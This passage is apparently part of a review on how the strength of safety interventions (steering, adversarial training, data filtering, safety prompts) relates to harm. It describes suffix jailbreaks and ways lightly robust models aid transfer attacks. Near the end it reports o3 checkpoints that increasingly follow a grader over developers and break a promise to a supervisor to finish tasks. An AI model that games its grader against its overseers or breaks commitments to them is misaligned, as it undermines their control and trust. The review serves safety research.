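Xiong and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, which is to change the examples used to build the vector. Instead of using only harmless requests, they paired harmless requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. In a test on Llama-3-8B, attack success on direct harmful requests was 4% without steering, 36% with the original vector and 5% with the new one. The new vector still reduced refusals of harmless requests, from 2% to 1%. Lowering the strength of the original vector might also have reduced the damage, but the model would probably have lost some of the helpfulness the developer wanted.

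## Adversarial training with small perturbations

Adversarial training protects a model by training it on inputs altered to cause mistakes. Attackers can use one image classifier to design images that fool others they have no access to, and these attacks can work better if the first classifier was trained on slightly altered images than if it was trained on heavily altered or unaltered ones. Training against weak attacks can also leave the classifier itself defenceless against stronger ones, and adversarial training on too few images can make it less robust than ordinary training would.

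### Two doses in one objective

An adversarial example is an input with a change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a model give a wrong answer. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce its average loss, a measure of its errors. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each example:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

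Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the change made to the image, f_θ(x + δ) is the model's output for the changed image, and L is the loss. The first dose is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed. At ε = 0, the formula describes ordinary training.

Researchers measure the size of a change to an image in two ways. The first is the largest change to any pixel value, in steps of 1/255. The second is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If they run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.1 spread evenly over the image moves each value by about a fifteenth of a step, while moving every value by 16 steps gives a length of about 24.

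The second dose is how thoroughly the developer searches for the worst δ. Finding the δ that maximizes the loss is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it. A one-step search computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then moves every value the full distance at once. A multi-step search takes smaller steps, recalculates after each one, and brings back any value that leaves the allowed range.

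Multi-step adversarial training takes about ten times as long as ordinary training, according to *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021). Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on unaltered images, according to earlier studies cited in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022). Developers therefore have reasons to use small perturbations or a weak search for them.

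### Lightly trained classifiers help attackers

In a transfer attack, the attacker designs an adversarial example on a source model whose weights they have, then uses it on a target model whose weights they don't have. The attacker can fairly easily make the target give a wrong answer, but making it give a particular wrong answer is harder.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested whether adversarial training changes how useful a classifier is as a source for attacks on other classifiers. They used versions of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, that other researchers had trained with perturbation budgets from 0 to 5 in Euclidean length. They altered 1,000 images, changing each pixel value by up to 16 steps, to make the source classify each image as a chosen wrong object. They then tested the altered images on other classifiers, none of which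 had adversarial training. The table gives the attack success rate for six of the ten target classifiers in their main comparison.

| Target | Source budget 0 | Source budget 0.1 | Source budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3% | 81.6% | 58.3% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
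| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks succeeded more often against all ten targets when the source model was adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1 than when it had no adversarial training. Raising the budget to 1 reduced the success rate against the eight convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier. For two of them, DenseNet121 and NASNetLarge, the rate fell below its level with no adversarial training. The success rate rose further at a budget of 1 against ViT and CLIP, which are transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

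The best budget also depends on the attack. These figures come from the most successful of three attack methods at budgets 0 and 0.1. With one of the other methods, success was higher at a budget of 1 than at 0.1 for eight of the ten targets.

Springer and colleagues ran a finer sweep on a related measure. They altered one image until the source model's internal features for it resembled those of a second image, then checked how similar the target model's features were for the same two images. A similarity of 1 means the two sets of features point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

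| Source budget | Xception | NASNetLarge | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.462 | 0.356 | 0.066 | 0.529 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.422 | 0.087 | 0.541 |
| 0.03 | 0.531 | 0.452 | 0.109 | 0.550 |
| 0.05 | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.129 | 0.563 |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.541 | 0.195 | 0.585 |
| 0.25 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.599 |
| 0.5 | 0.572 | 0.482 | 0.206 | 0.606 |
| 1 | 0.543 | 0.437 | 0.203 | 0.613 |
| 3 | 0.449 | 0.315 | 0.120 | 0.581 |
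| 5 | 0.404 | 0.271 | 0.086 | 0.566 |

This is claim B, in which the worst dose lies between zero and full. For Xception and NASNetLarge, the two largest perturbation budgets brought feature similarity below the baseline. For ViT and CLIP, similarity fell from its peak but stayed above the baseline. Feature similarity is not itself a harm, but attack success also kept falling as the budget rose above 1.

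Each figure is an average over 9,900 pairs of images, so chance differences between images matter little, but the researchers had only one source network at each budget. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained three at each budget on two smaller sets of images, and again found that attack success rose at small budgets and fell at larger ones. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a source trained at a small budget raised the success of one attack from 28.7% to 52.1% against VGG16 and from 18.3% to 59.3% against MobileNetV2. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The same attack's success rose from 79.9% to 87.8% against one target but fell from 93.0% to 92.2% against another, where it had little room to improve.

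A study that pools small and large perturbation budgets can miss this peak. Zhang and colleagues cite a large earlier study that found no strong correlation between adversarial training and the success of transfer attacks in realistic conditions. They object that small budgets help the attacker and large ones hinder them. When pooled, these effects can cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero even though the training strongly affects the attacks.

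More adversarial training does not always make a source model less useful to attackers, though. Springer and colleagues also attacked targets that had been adversarially trained at a budget of 3. Attacks from a source without adversarial training failed to transfer to these targets, but success rose substantially as the source became more robust. If most deployed classifiers were adversarially trained, a developer who increased the budget to protect other people's models could instead make those models easier to attack.

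The harm is to other models, not to the lightly trained classifier itself, so its developer could test it thoroughly without noticing the problem. Releasing another such classifier probably adds little danger, since attackers can already train or download a source model, as Springer and colleagues did. The finding matters more to the owners of target models, who may underestimate transfer attacks if they test only with ordinary source models.

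### Why the harm peaks at a small budget

Zhang and colleagues explain the peak by two properties of the source. Both concern the gradient of the loss, the direction in which changing the image increases the loss fastest. Attackers follow this direction to design adversarial examples.

The first property is smoothness, or how little the gradient changes as the image changes. On a smooth model, the same attack direction keeps raising the loss over a wider region, so the attack is more likely to work on another model too. If the model is rough, the best direction depends on the exact image and on quirks of that model. The researchers measure roughness by σ, the largest curvature of the loss around an image.

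The second is gradient similarity, or how closely the source's gradient g_F and the target's gradient g_G point the same way:

S = (g_F · g_G) / (‖g_F‖ ‖g_G‖)

If S is 1, the direction that fools the source is also the best direction for fooling the target, and if S is 0, the two directions are unrelated.

Adversarial training makes a model smoother. The loss on the worst version of an image equals the loss on the original plus the increase that the attack causes. If the original is at a low point of the loss, where small changes in any direction can only raise it, the increase is approximately

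½ σ ε²

Training to reduce this term pushes the curvature σ down, and doubling the perturbation budget quadruples that pressure. Real images are only roughly at such low points, but the measurements agree with the prediction. Curvature fell steeply at small budgets and levelled off at larger ones, because the models were already very smooth.

Gradient similarity fell gradually as the budget rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that altered images differ from natural ones in ways that matter to a model, so a classifier trained on them learns something different. Springer and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that ordinary classifiers rely partly on fragile patterns that small changes can disrupt. A heavily trained classifier ignores many of those patterns, so an attack designed on it leaves them intact and ordinary classifiers still classify the image correctly.

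At small perturbation budgets, the source model gains a lot of smoothness and loses little similarity, which helps the attacker. At large budgets, it keeps losing similarity but has little smoothness left to gain.

The evidence for this account is good but mostly correlational. Across sources trained in many different ways, smoothness and similarity together accounted for between 69% and 92% of the variation in attack success, depending on the target and the size of the attack. Experiments with other kinds of training also support it. Blending pairs of training images reduced similarity, and the strongest setting cut the success of attacks on one CIFAR-10 target from 79.9% to 31.3%. Sharpness-aware minimisation, the technique that made unlearning harder to reverse, makes models smoother without changing their training images. It raised the success of the same attack to 97.5%, compared with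 87.8% for light adversarial training. Developers often use this technique to improve accuracy, so they can produce a better source for attackers even without adversarial training.

### Weak search and catastrophic overfitting

Using less computation to search for perturbations can damage the trained model itself. In catastrophic overfitting, a classifier trained with a one-step search suddenly becomes very good at resisting one-step attacks and loses its resistance to stronger ones. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps, this happened at around the thirteenth pass. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) report in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that accuracy against multi-step attacks typically falls to about 0% and rarely recovers by itself.

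Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli investigated the collapse by mapping how the model classified images as they were changed by larger amounts in the direction chosen by the one-step search. After the collapse, small changes in that direction fooled the model more effectively than large ones. Suppose a model classifies an image correctly when it is unchanged and when every pixel value changes by 8, but wrongly when every value changes by 3. One-step training checks only the change of 8, so it finds no mistake to correct. A multi-step search also tries smaller changes and can find the error. The researchers also saw a collapse with a different one-step method, which sets the size of its own changes. Those changes became too small to fool the model.

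A collapsed classifier is not clearly worse than one with no adversarial training, since an ordinary classifier usually has almost no resistance to strong attacks of this size either. The main danger is that a developer who tests the model with the attack used in training may miss the collapse, because accuracy on that test jumps just as the model loses its resistance to strong attacks.

The two doses also interact. An earlier study that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe found that plain one-step training collapsed when the budget exceeded 6 steps per pixel value. Starting the search from a random point raised the limit to 9. A developer who increases the budget beyond such a limit without strengthening the search can go from partial protection to almost none. Longer training can also cause this collapse, so stopping beforehand gives a safer model than continuing, even though that model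 is undertrained.

Researchers have since found several ways to prevent the collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli started from a random point but did not force the final change back within the budget. Accuracy against a strong multi-step attack rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training worked at budgets of up to 11 steps instead of 8. Later researchers added stronger noise to the starting point, which prevents the collapse at smaller budgets without extra computation. At larger budgets, they also had to penalise models whose loss curves sharply near the training images.

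De Palma and colleagues tried certified training, which calculates limits on a network's outputs for every change within the budget and trains the network to keep those limits favourable. One such method, tuned for the purpose, prevented the collapse using only a one-step search. In a few settings it matched or beat training with a five-step search. At large budgets on CIFAR-10, with shallower networks and longer training, certified training alone beat training with a ten-step search. One-step training can therefore succeed, but developers still need to test the result with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

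### When the trained model is worse than the untrained one

Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a classifier less robust than ordinary training when training examples are scarce and the attack is directed, meaning that it removes information about what the image shows. Under these conditions, a stronger training attack does more damage. Directed attacks include covering part of an object with a black square and blurring or darkening a moving bird. A person can still recognise the object in the altered image.

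The researchers prove the effect for a simple case. Each example belongs to one of two classes and has d numbers. Only the first number carries information about the class, and the rest are random noise. The attack changes the first number by up to a fixed amount. If there are fewer than d − 1 training examples, a linear classifier that separates them with the widest possible margin has a robust error, the share of new examples it gets wrong under attack, of

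error = Φ( −(r/2 − ε) / φ )

Here r is the distance between the two classes on the first number, ε is the training budget, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The quantity φ is positive and depends on the training examples and the size of the test attack, but not on ε, so a larger training budget always means a higher error. With r = 12 and φ = 2.2, about the value of φ in one of the paper's simulations, the error is 0.3% at a training budget of 0, 3.5% at 2, and 18% at 4.

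This happens because training on attacked examples brings the two classes closer together on the only useful number. The classifier then puts less weight on that number and more on the noise. With few examples, some pattern in the noise will separate the training set perfectly by chance, but it won't work on new examples.

Tests on real images gave similar results. The researchers trained four networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with or without adversarial training against 2×2-pixel black squares. They then tested the networks with the square in every possible position.

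| Network | Adversarial training | Wrong on unaltered images | Answer changes under attack | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | No | 44% | 50% | 64% |
| ResNet34 | Yes | 52% | 40% | 66% |
| ResNet50 | No | 45% | 47% | 62% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 53% | 45% | 68% |
| VGG11 | No | 40% | 43% | 55% |
| VGG11 | Yes | 48% | 34% | 63% |
| VGG16 | No | 41% | 48% | 60% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 50% | 42% | 65% |

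Adversarial training made every network's answers more stable under attack, but it also made more of them wrong before the attack. The second effect outweighed the first. A tester who counted only how often the attack changed an answer would have reported an improvement. The gap for ResNet34 is only two points, but all four networks changed in the same direction.

The search in this experiment considered several promising positions for the square, and the researchers trained the model on the most damaging one. When they let the search consider more positions, the model's answers became even more stable, but its errors rose faster, both on unaltered images and under attack. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, the failure comes from a weak search, and strengthening the search prevents it.

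In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to distinguish water birds from land birds using 20 images. The attack darkened or brightened the bird. Pretraining the network on ImageNet, a large dataset, did not prevent the problem. Stopping each run at its best point reduced the gap but did not close it. The error under attack was 33.5% with adversarial training and 29.1% without.

These results support claim A but count against claim B, because robust error generally rose with the training budget, so a larger budget would not have helped. More data did help, since adversarial training against changes in lighting became useful at roughly 200 training images, and adversarial training against motion blur was harmful with 20 images but useful with 50.

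### Training language models on short attacks

For a language model, the equivalent of an altered image is an altered prompt. In a suffix attack, the attacker adds a string of optimised text to the end of a harmful request. Longer suffixes are generally more effective, but producing them for training takes a lot of memory and time. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked how long the suffixes used in training need to be. They trained models to minimise

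α L_adv + (1 − α) L_utility

The first term, L_adv, is small when the model gives safe answers to harmful requests with suffixes attached. The second, L_utility, is small when the model answers ordinary requests well. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The dose in the experiments is the length of the training suffixes.

In tests on five open models, training on suffixes of 20 tokens cut the success rate of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. Attack success was also positively correlated with the ratio

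√M_test / M_train

where M_test is the length of the attacker's suffix and M_train is the length used in training. For a 120-token attack and 20-token training, the ratio is about 0.55. If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the developer can restore the same ratio by doubling the training length to 40.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a limit on the error under attack depends on this ratio. They prove it for a much simpler system, a one-layer linear transformer that learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt. The proof is a possible explanation for the pattern in real models, but it doesn't guarantee that they will follow it.

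These results suggest that partial adversarial training is better than none. Training on short suffixes protected the models against much longer ones, and longer training suffixes generally protected them better. The ratio becomes infinite when M_train is zero, so it can't describe the change from no adversarial training to training on very short suffixes. It therefore doesn't rule out a small rise in harm at very short lengths, but the 20-token results show no sign of one.

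The findings on image classifiers may still apply to language models in other circumstances. Fu and colleagues measured attacks on the trained models themselves, so they did not test whether attacks developed on a lightly trained language model work better against other models. They varied the length of the training suffixes but used a strong search to produce them, so they did not test the weak search that causes catastrophic overfitting. The prompt-injection defences that may have taught models to spot suspicious words are a closer parallel to that failure. The low-sample result is less clearly relevant to suffix attacks, because they leave the harmful request intact, and with it the evidence that the model should refuse. It might apply to attacks that disguise the request itself, if the developer has only a few examples to train on.

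Some developers avoid the compute-intensive search for adversarial text by altering the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. This makes the training more like that of an image classifier, in that developers choose a perturbation budget and a number of search steps. If language models can suffer catastrophic overfitting, it would make sense to look for it in training that combines a large budget with a one-step search.

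## Covering only part of the data, the training run or the agents

A safety measure can cover at most all of the data, the training run or the agents, whereas the attacks used in adversarial training have no maximum size. Researchers can therefore compare partial coverage with both no coverage and full coverage. Where they have done this, partial coverage was usually better than none but, more surprisingly, sometimes better than full coverage too.

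### Removing some of the unsafe images

Image generators learn from large collections of captioned pictures, some of them violent, sexual or hateful. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured how much removing those pictures helps. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on several versions of a dataset of about eight million images, changing only the share that an automated classifier had marked unsafe. Each trained model generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to draw out unsafe content.

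Unsafe images made up 1.2% of the original collection, and the researchers created versions with higher shares by repeating those images. The unfiltered baseline in the table is the most contaminated version.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe images removed | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | None | 26.4% |
| 5% | About 50% | 25.5% |
| 1.2% | About 88% | 20.6% |
| 0% | All | 16.6% |

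Unsafe output fell at every step, so partial filtering was better than none and worse than full filtering. But removing half of the unsafe images gave only about a tenth of the total improvement, while removing the last 12% gave about two-fifths. The repeated images probably don't explain this pattern. When the researchers put all 96,000 unsafe images, once each, into a set of one million, the unsafe share was again 9.6% and the model's rate of unsafe output was 26.2%.

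Friedrich and colleagues trained the 0% and 1.2% models five times each. Average unsafe rates ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% for the fully filtered models and from 21.6% to 22.0% for the 1.2% models, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. They did not repeat the 5% and 9.6% models, and the 0.9-point difference between them could be noise. Hateful images also broke the pattern, making up 0.57% of outputs with full filtering and 0.45% at 1.2% contamination, but that is a difference of only 12 images in 10,000.

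Filtering covered the pictures but not the web data used to train the text encoder, a separate network that interprets prompts. Switching to an encoder trained to suppress unsafe concepts cut the fully filtered model's rate from 16.6% to 9.6%.

Later training reduced the benefit of filtering. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 attractive, safe images, the fully filtered model produced unsafe images 25.3% of the time and the 1.2% model 26.6%. The researchers suspect both models had become better at producing realistic images of every kind.

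### Toxic text that makes later treatment work better

With language models, later training can reverse the ranking. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained two models at each share of 4chan posts, from 0% to 25% of the total in steps of five percentage points. An automated tool scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

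The models' toxicity rose with the share of 4chan data, up to 20%, much as it did for the image generators. The results changed when the researchers then tried to make the models less toxic.

| Later treatment | Toxicity, clean data only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
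| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison has to include that effect. With weak steering, the 10% model was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its prediction loss rose less, to 2.65 instead of 2.88 (both started near 2.6). The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where the 10% model with weak steering only matched the clean model with medium steering, though its prediction loss again rose less.

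Toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% 4chan and rose at higher shares, but stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the score was lowest at 15% (26.9) and rose to 29.3 at 20%. If filtering is the intervention, removing all the 4chan posts was the worst choice for a developer who planned to steer the model, and removing some was the best. This satisfies claim A, because complete filtering did more harm than leaving in all the posts. It does not satisfy claim B, because the largest dose of filtering was the worst. A developer who planned no further treatment would still do best to filter everything.

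Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of | v(i) · v(j) |

where each v is a direction of length one. Suppose the direction for toxicity is (1, 0) and the direction for medical vocabulary is (0.8, 0.6), which gives an entanglement of 0.8. Steering that subtracts two units of toxicity then also subtracts 1.6 units of medical vocabulary. If the two directions were at right angles, it would subtract none.

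In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. Toxicity is rare in clean text, so adding toxic posts should have the same effect. The language model results fit this, since simple classifiers applied to the model's activations recognised toxic text slightly better after training with 25% 4chan than with none. The steering method acts on the 30 parts of the network where such classifiers do best. This explains the improvement but not the decline above 10% 4chan. Perhaps the model's underlying toxicity was then growing faster than steering could offset.

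The researchers also tested attacks that add optimised text to harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Starting partway through pretraining

Developers can rewrite or label harmful text instead of removing it, and can choose when in pretraining to introduce the treated text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, rewrote some harmful passages to explain the dangers, turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and scattered a warning marker through others. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding this text from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. The models saw only safe text before then, and a fourth model saw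 only safe text throughout, so the treatment covered 100%, 80%, 40% or none of the run.

The researchers generated answers with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam. Ordinary sampling draws each token from the ten most likely. SafeBeam tracks ten partial answers and discards the half most likely to produce the warning marker next. The table shows which starting points gave the lowest attack success rates.

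| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Attacks with optimised text | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Straight after pretraining, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. Partial coverage was better than none, and on three of the four tests it was also better than full coverage under ordinary sampling. The worse results from full coverage are a case of over-application and support neither claim A nor claim B. After instruction training, all attack success rates were in single digits, so the differences were small.

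SafeBeam probably works better with an early start because it relies on the marker, and a model that sees the marker for longer learns its meaning better. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the marker that way. Sam and colleagues suggest that safety training may last better if the model has first absorbed general knowledge from safe text, but they did not test this explanation. Models that started earlier also saw more treated text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. They did not measure how much the results would vary if they repeated the pretraining.

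Dose zero in this experiment is also a safety measure, since all unsafe text was filtered out of that model's training data. No model was trained on the raw text, so the results don't show whether any of these approaches was worse than doing nothing. They fit with the 4chan results, suggesting that a model may need some exposure to harmful material to learn to avoid it. Alternatively, the refusals in the treated text might be enough to explain the difference.

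### Giving only some agents a safety prompt

When models work in teams, a developer might apply a safety measure to only some of them. Even covering every model may not make the team safe. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tested six leading models in teams where one model assigns tasks to others, and found that individually safe models did not reliably make a safe team.

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, varied the share of agents that received a safety prompt. (This is the study of simulated groups introduced earlier as *Alignment Backfire*; iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment.) Ten agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, played residents of a facility whose managers made increasingly coercive demands over 15 turns, including sexual ones. The prompt told agents to refuse to take part in harm and to resist group pressure. Fukui scored each group with a "collective pathology"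 index:

index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual words) − z(protective words)

Each z is the number of standard deviations above or below average. Private thoughts are text in brackets or asterisks. Software counted the words that matched keyword lists. The first study had 15 runs for each combination of language and share.

| Agents with the safety prompt | Index, English | Index, Japanese |
|---|---|---|
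| 0% | +1.27 | −0.52 |
| 20% | +0.32 | −0.34 |
| 50% | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 80% | −0.39 | +0.25 |
| 100% | −1.22 | +1.00 |

In English, partial coverage was better than none and worse than full. In Japanese, the index rose with coverage, which Fukui calls alignment backfire. On this measure, full coverage in Japanese looked worse than none, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the runs varied too much to distinguish any partial share from none. Fukui also tested whether the index changed direction as coverage increased and found no sign of this in either language.

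A larger study covered 16 languages in 1,174 runs, about 15 per combination. Fukui reports that the index rose in eight languages, by an average of only 0.19, and fell in the other eight. Where it rose, private thoughts increased by 0.50, sexual words fell by 0.23 and protective words rose by 0.08, so the whole increase came from private thoughts. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, compares these thoughts to the withdrawal of offenders who learn the language of treatment without changing their behaviour, but they could equally be a sign of agents working out how to resist.

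A second index, for "dissociation", rose in 15 of the 16 languages, and Fukui concludes that there is no safe dose. But this index adds protective words and subtracts sexual ones, so a prompt that worked as intended would raise it.

A few languages show the pattern of claim B. In Turkish, the pathology index was 1.1 with no safety prompts, 1.7 when 70% of agents had one, and 0.8 when all did. In Thai, it was about 2.5 when none or all of the agents had one, and 3.2 in between. With 16 languages and so few runs for each, a couple of peaks could easily have arisen by chance, and across all the languages Fukui found no change of slope at 50%. The table of results also contains errors. For example, it lists an increase of 1.52 for Italian, although the index went from −0.370 to −0.358.

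The backfire did not appear in the other two models Fukui tested, GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model, though a modest effect could have gone unnoticed with only ten runs per combination. The safety prompt was also in English whatever language the agents spoke, so Llama may have handled the mixture of English and Japanese badly. The study is therefore weak evidence that safety prompts can make a group behave worse, and even weaker evidence that prompting only some agents is worse than prompting none. The English result is more credible because the index fell in all three models, although the fall in Qwen was not statistically significant. In Llama, giving the prompt to two of the ten agents produced 38% of the improvement from giving it to all ten.

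## How to test a safety intervention across its range of strength

Many of the studies described so far compared only one dose with the baseline, or tried several doses with too few training runs to rule out chance. To find out whether a partial dose does harm, and whether a larger dose would remove that harm, an evaluator needs to compare a range of doses with the baseline, using enough training runs at each dose.

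### Putting the dose on a common scale

Raw steering strengths aren't comparable between models. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applied the same steering protocol to two models, with strengths of 8 to 14 for Llama and 200 to 1,200 for Gemma. Most of the difference came from a convention about vector length. A sweep from 0 to 20 would have covered Llama's useful range but almost none of Gemma's.

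The usual remedy is to state the strength as a fraction of the activations' own size. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length one and ‖h‖ is the length of the activations at that token. At α = 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as the activations, in any layer of any model. Without this correction, a push of length 5 would be 10% of activations of length 50 but only 1% of activations of length 500. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) sweeps the raw strength and reports the relative strength beside it, so that other researchers can both repeat the experiment and compare it with work on other models.

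Evaluators who scale an intervention by the average activation size need to leave padding tokens out of that average. These are filler tokens that make all the prompts in a batch equally long. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) included them in its average, so the scale could depend on how much padding there was.

Evaluators can also define the dose by its result. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) fixes the cosine similarity between the steered activations and the target direction, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Every prompt then ends up equally aligned with the target, but prompts that start further away get a larger push. Evaluators who use this scale should also report the size of the push, because large pushes tend to damage a model's other abilities.

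A sweep should vary only the intervention's strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering early layers gave more erratic results, so changing both layer and strength mixes their effects. For unlearning, where the settings of different methods aren't comparable, evaluators can match models on forget accuracy instead.

### Zero, low doses and checkpoints

The baseline should run through the same software as the treated model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ran its steering code at zero strength and always took the model's most likely next token, so any difference from the original answers had to come from the system running the model. An evaluator who reuses old baseline answers could mistake such a difference for an effect of the intervention.

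Most of the doses should be low, because a side effect can grow faster than the benefit. In the experiments on transfer attacks, harm to some target models peaked at a perturbation budget of 0.1, in a range that went up to 5. Seven evenly spaced doses would have started at about 0.7, well past the peak. Doses that roughly double each time cover a wide range with fewer tests. For relative steering strength, they might be 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.

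Training a separate model for every dose is expensive, but developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and each checkpoint can serve as a dose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 to test whether the run taught the model to do what it believed its grader rewarded, even against the wishes of users or developers. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

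They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and the developers preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If R₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often it uses that style when the developers do, the gap is

Δ = log( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − log( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

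A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other authority. The researchers repeated this for three coding styles and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint, or 144 in all, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations.

On average, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader, and changed comparatively little in the others. Those other pairings were a control, and showed that later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about any authority. In the grader pairings, the rise was nearly monotonic on two of the four main evaluations, but smaller and less certain on the other two.

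Another test measured how often the model would break a promise to a supervisor to finish a task. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. This test used only two checkpoints, so it can't show how the rates changed between them.

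The experiment does show why a treated model needs a matched control. After fine-tuning, both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the original had, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. If the researchers had made only the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty, and compared it with the original checkpoint, they might have mistaken an effect of the documents' subject for an effect of that belief.

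The dose in this study was capabilities training, but evaluators could use the same design for safety training if they allow for two weaknesses of checkpoints. Checkpoints from one run can't show whether another run would follow the same course. A checkpoint may also differ from a finished run with less data, because developers usually make the training steps smaller towards the end of a run. A model halfway through 10,000 examples hasn't had the small final steps that a model gets when it finishes training on 5,000. If harm peaks at a checkpoint, the evaluator should confirm the peak with a few complete runs at that dose.

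### Varying the attack as well as the dose

Researchers who study image classifiers have long recommended plotting results across a range of strengths, but they usually vary the strength of the attack instead of the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends plotting attack success against the perturbation budget (the largest change the attacker may make to an image) and raising the budget until the attack always succeeds. True success can't fall as the budget rises, because an attacker who may make a large change can also make a small one. If measured success falls, the attack is probably faulty.

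The same reasoning doesn't apply to how strongly a defence is applied, because a classifier trained with a larger perturbation budget is a different classifier and may really be easier to attack. But if a defence has a setting that should make attacks harder, the guide recommends that researchers show the model becomes vulnerable when they set it wrongly, for instance too low.

Researchers were slow to adopt these curves. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that 12 of 22 papers from three leading conferences tested only one attack budget. They also showed that the choice of budget can decide which defence looks better. When an attack could change each pixel value by one step out of 255, a classifier with standard adversarial training made errors on 38% of images, compared with 43% for another defence.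 At eight steps, the classifier with standard adversarial training did worse, with errors on 92% of images compared with 73%.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used full curves to compare 16 defences, but according to *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), current benchmarks still test at a single budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, 17 defences on one set of images moved at least five places in the ranking. They propose ranking each defence by how far its whole curve falls short of the best result at each budget. This ranking is more stable, but it reduces each curve to a single number, which can't show where the curve changes direction.

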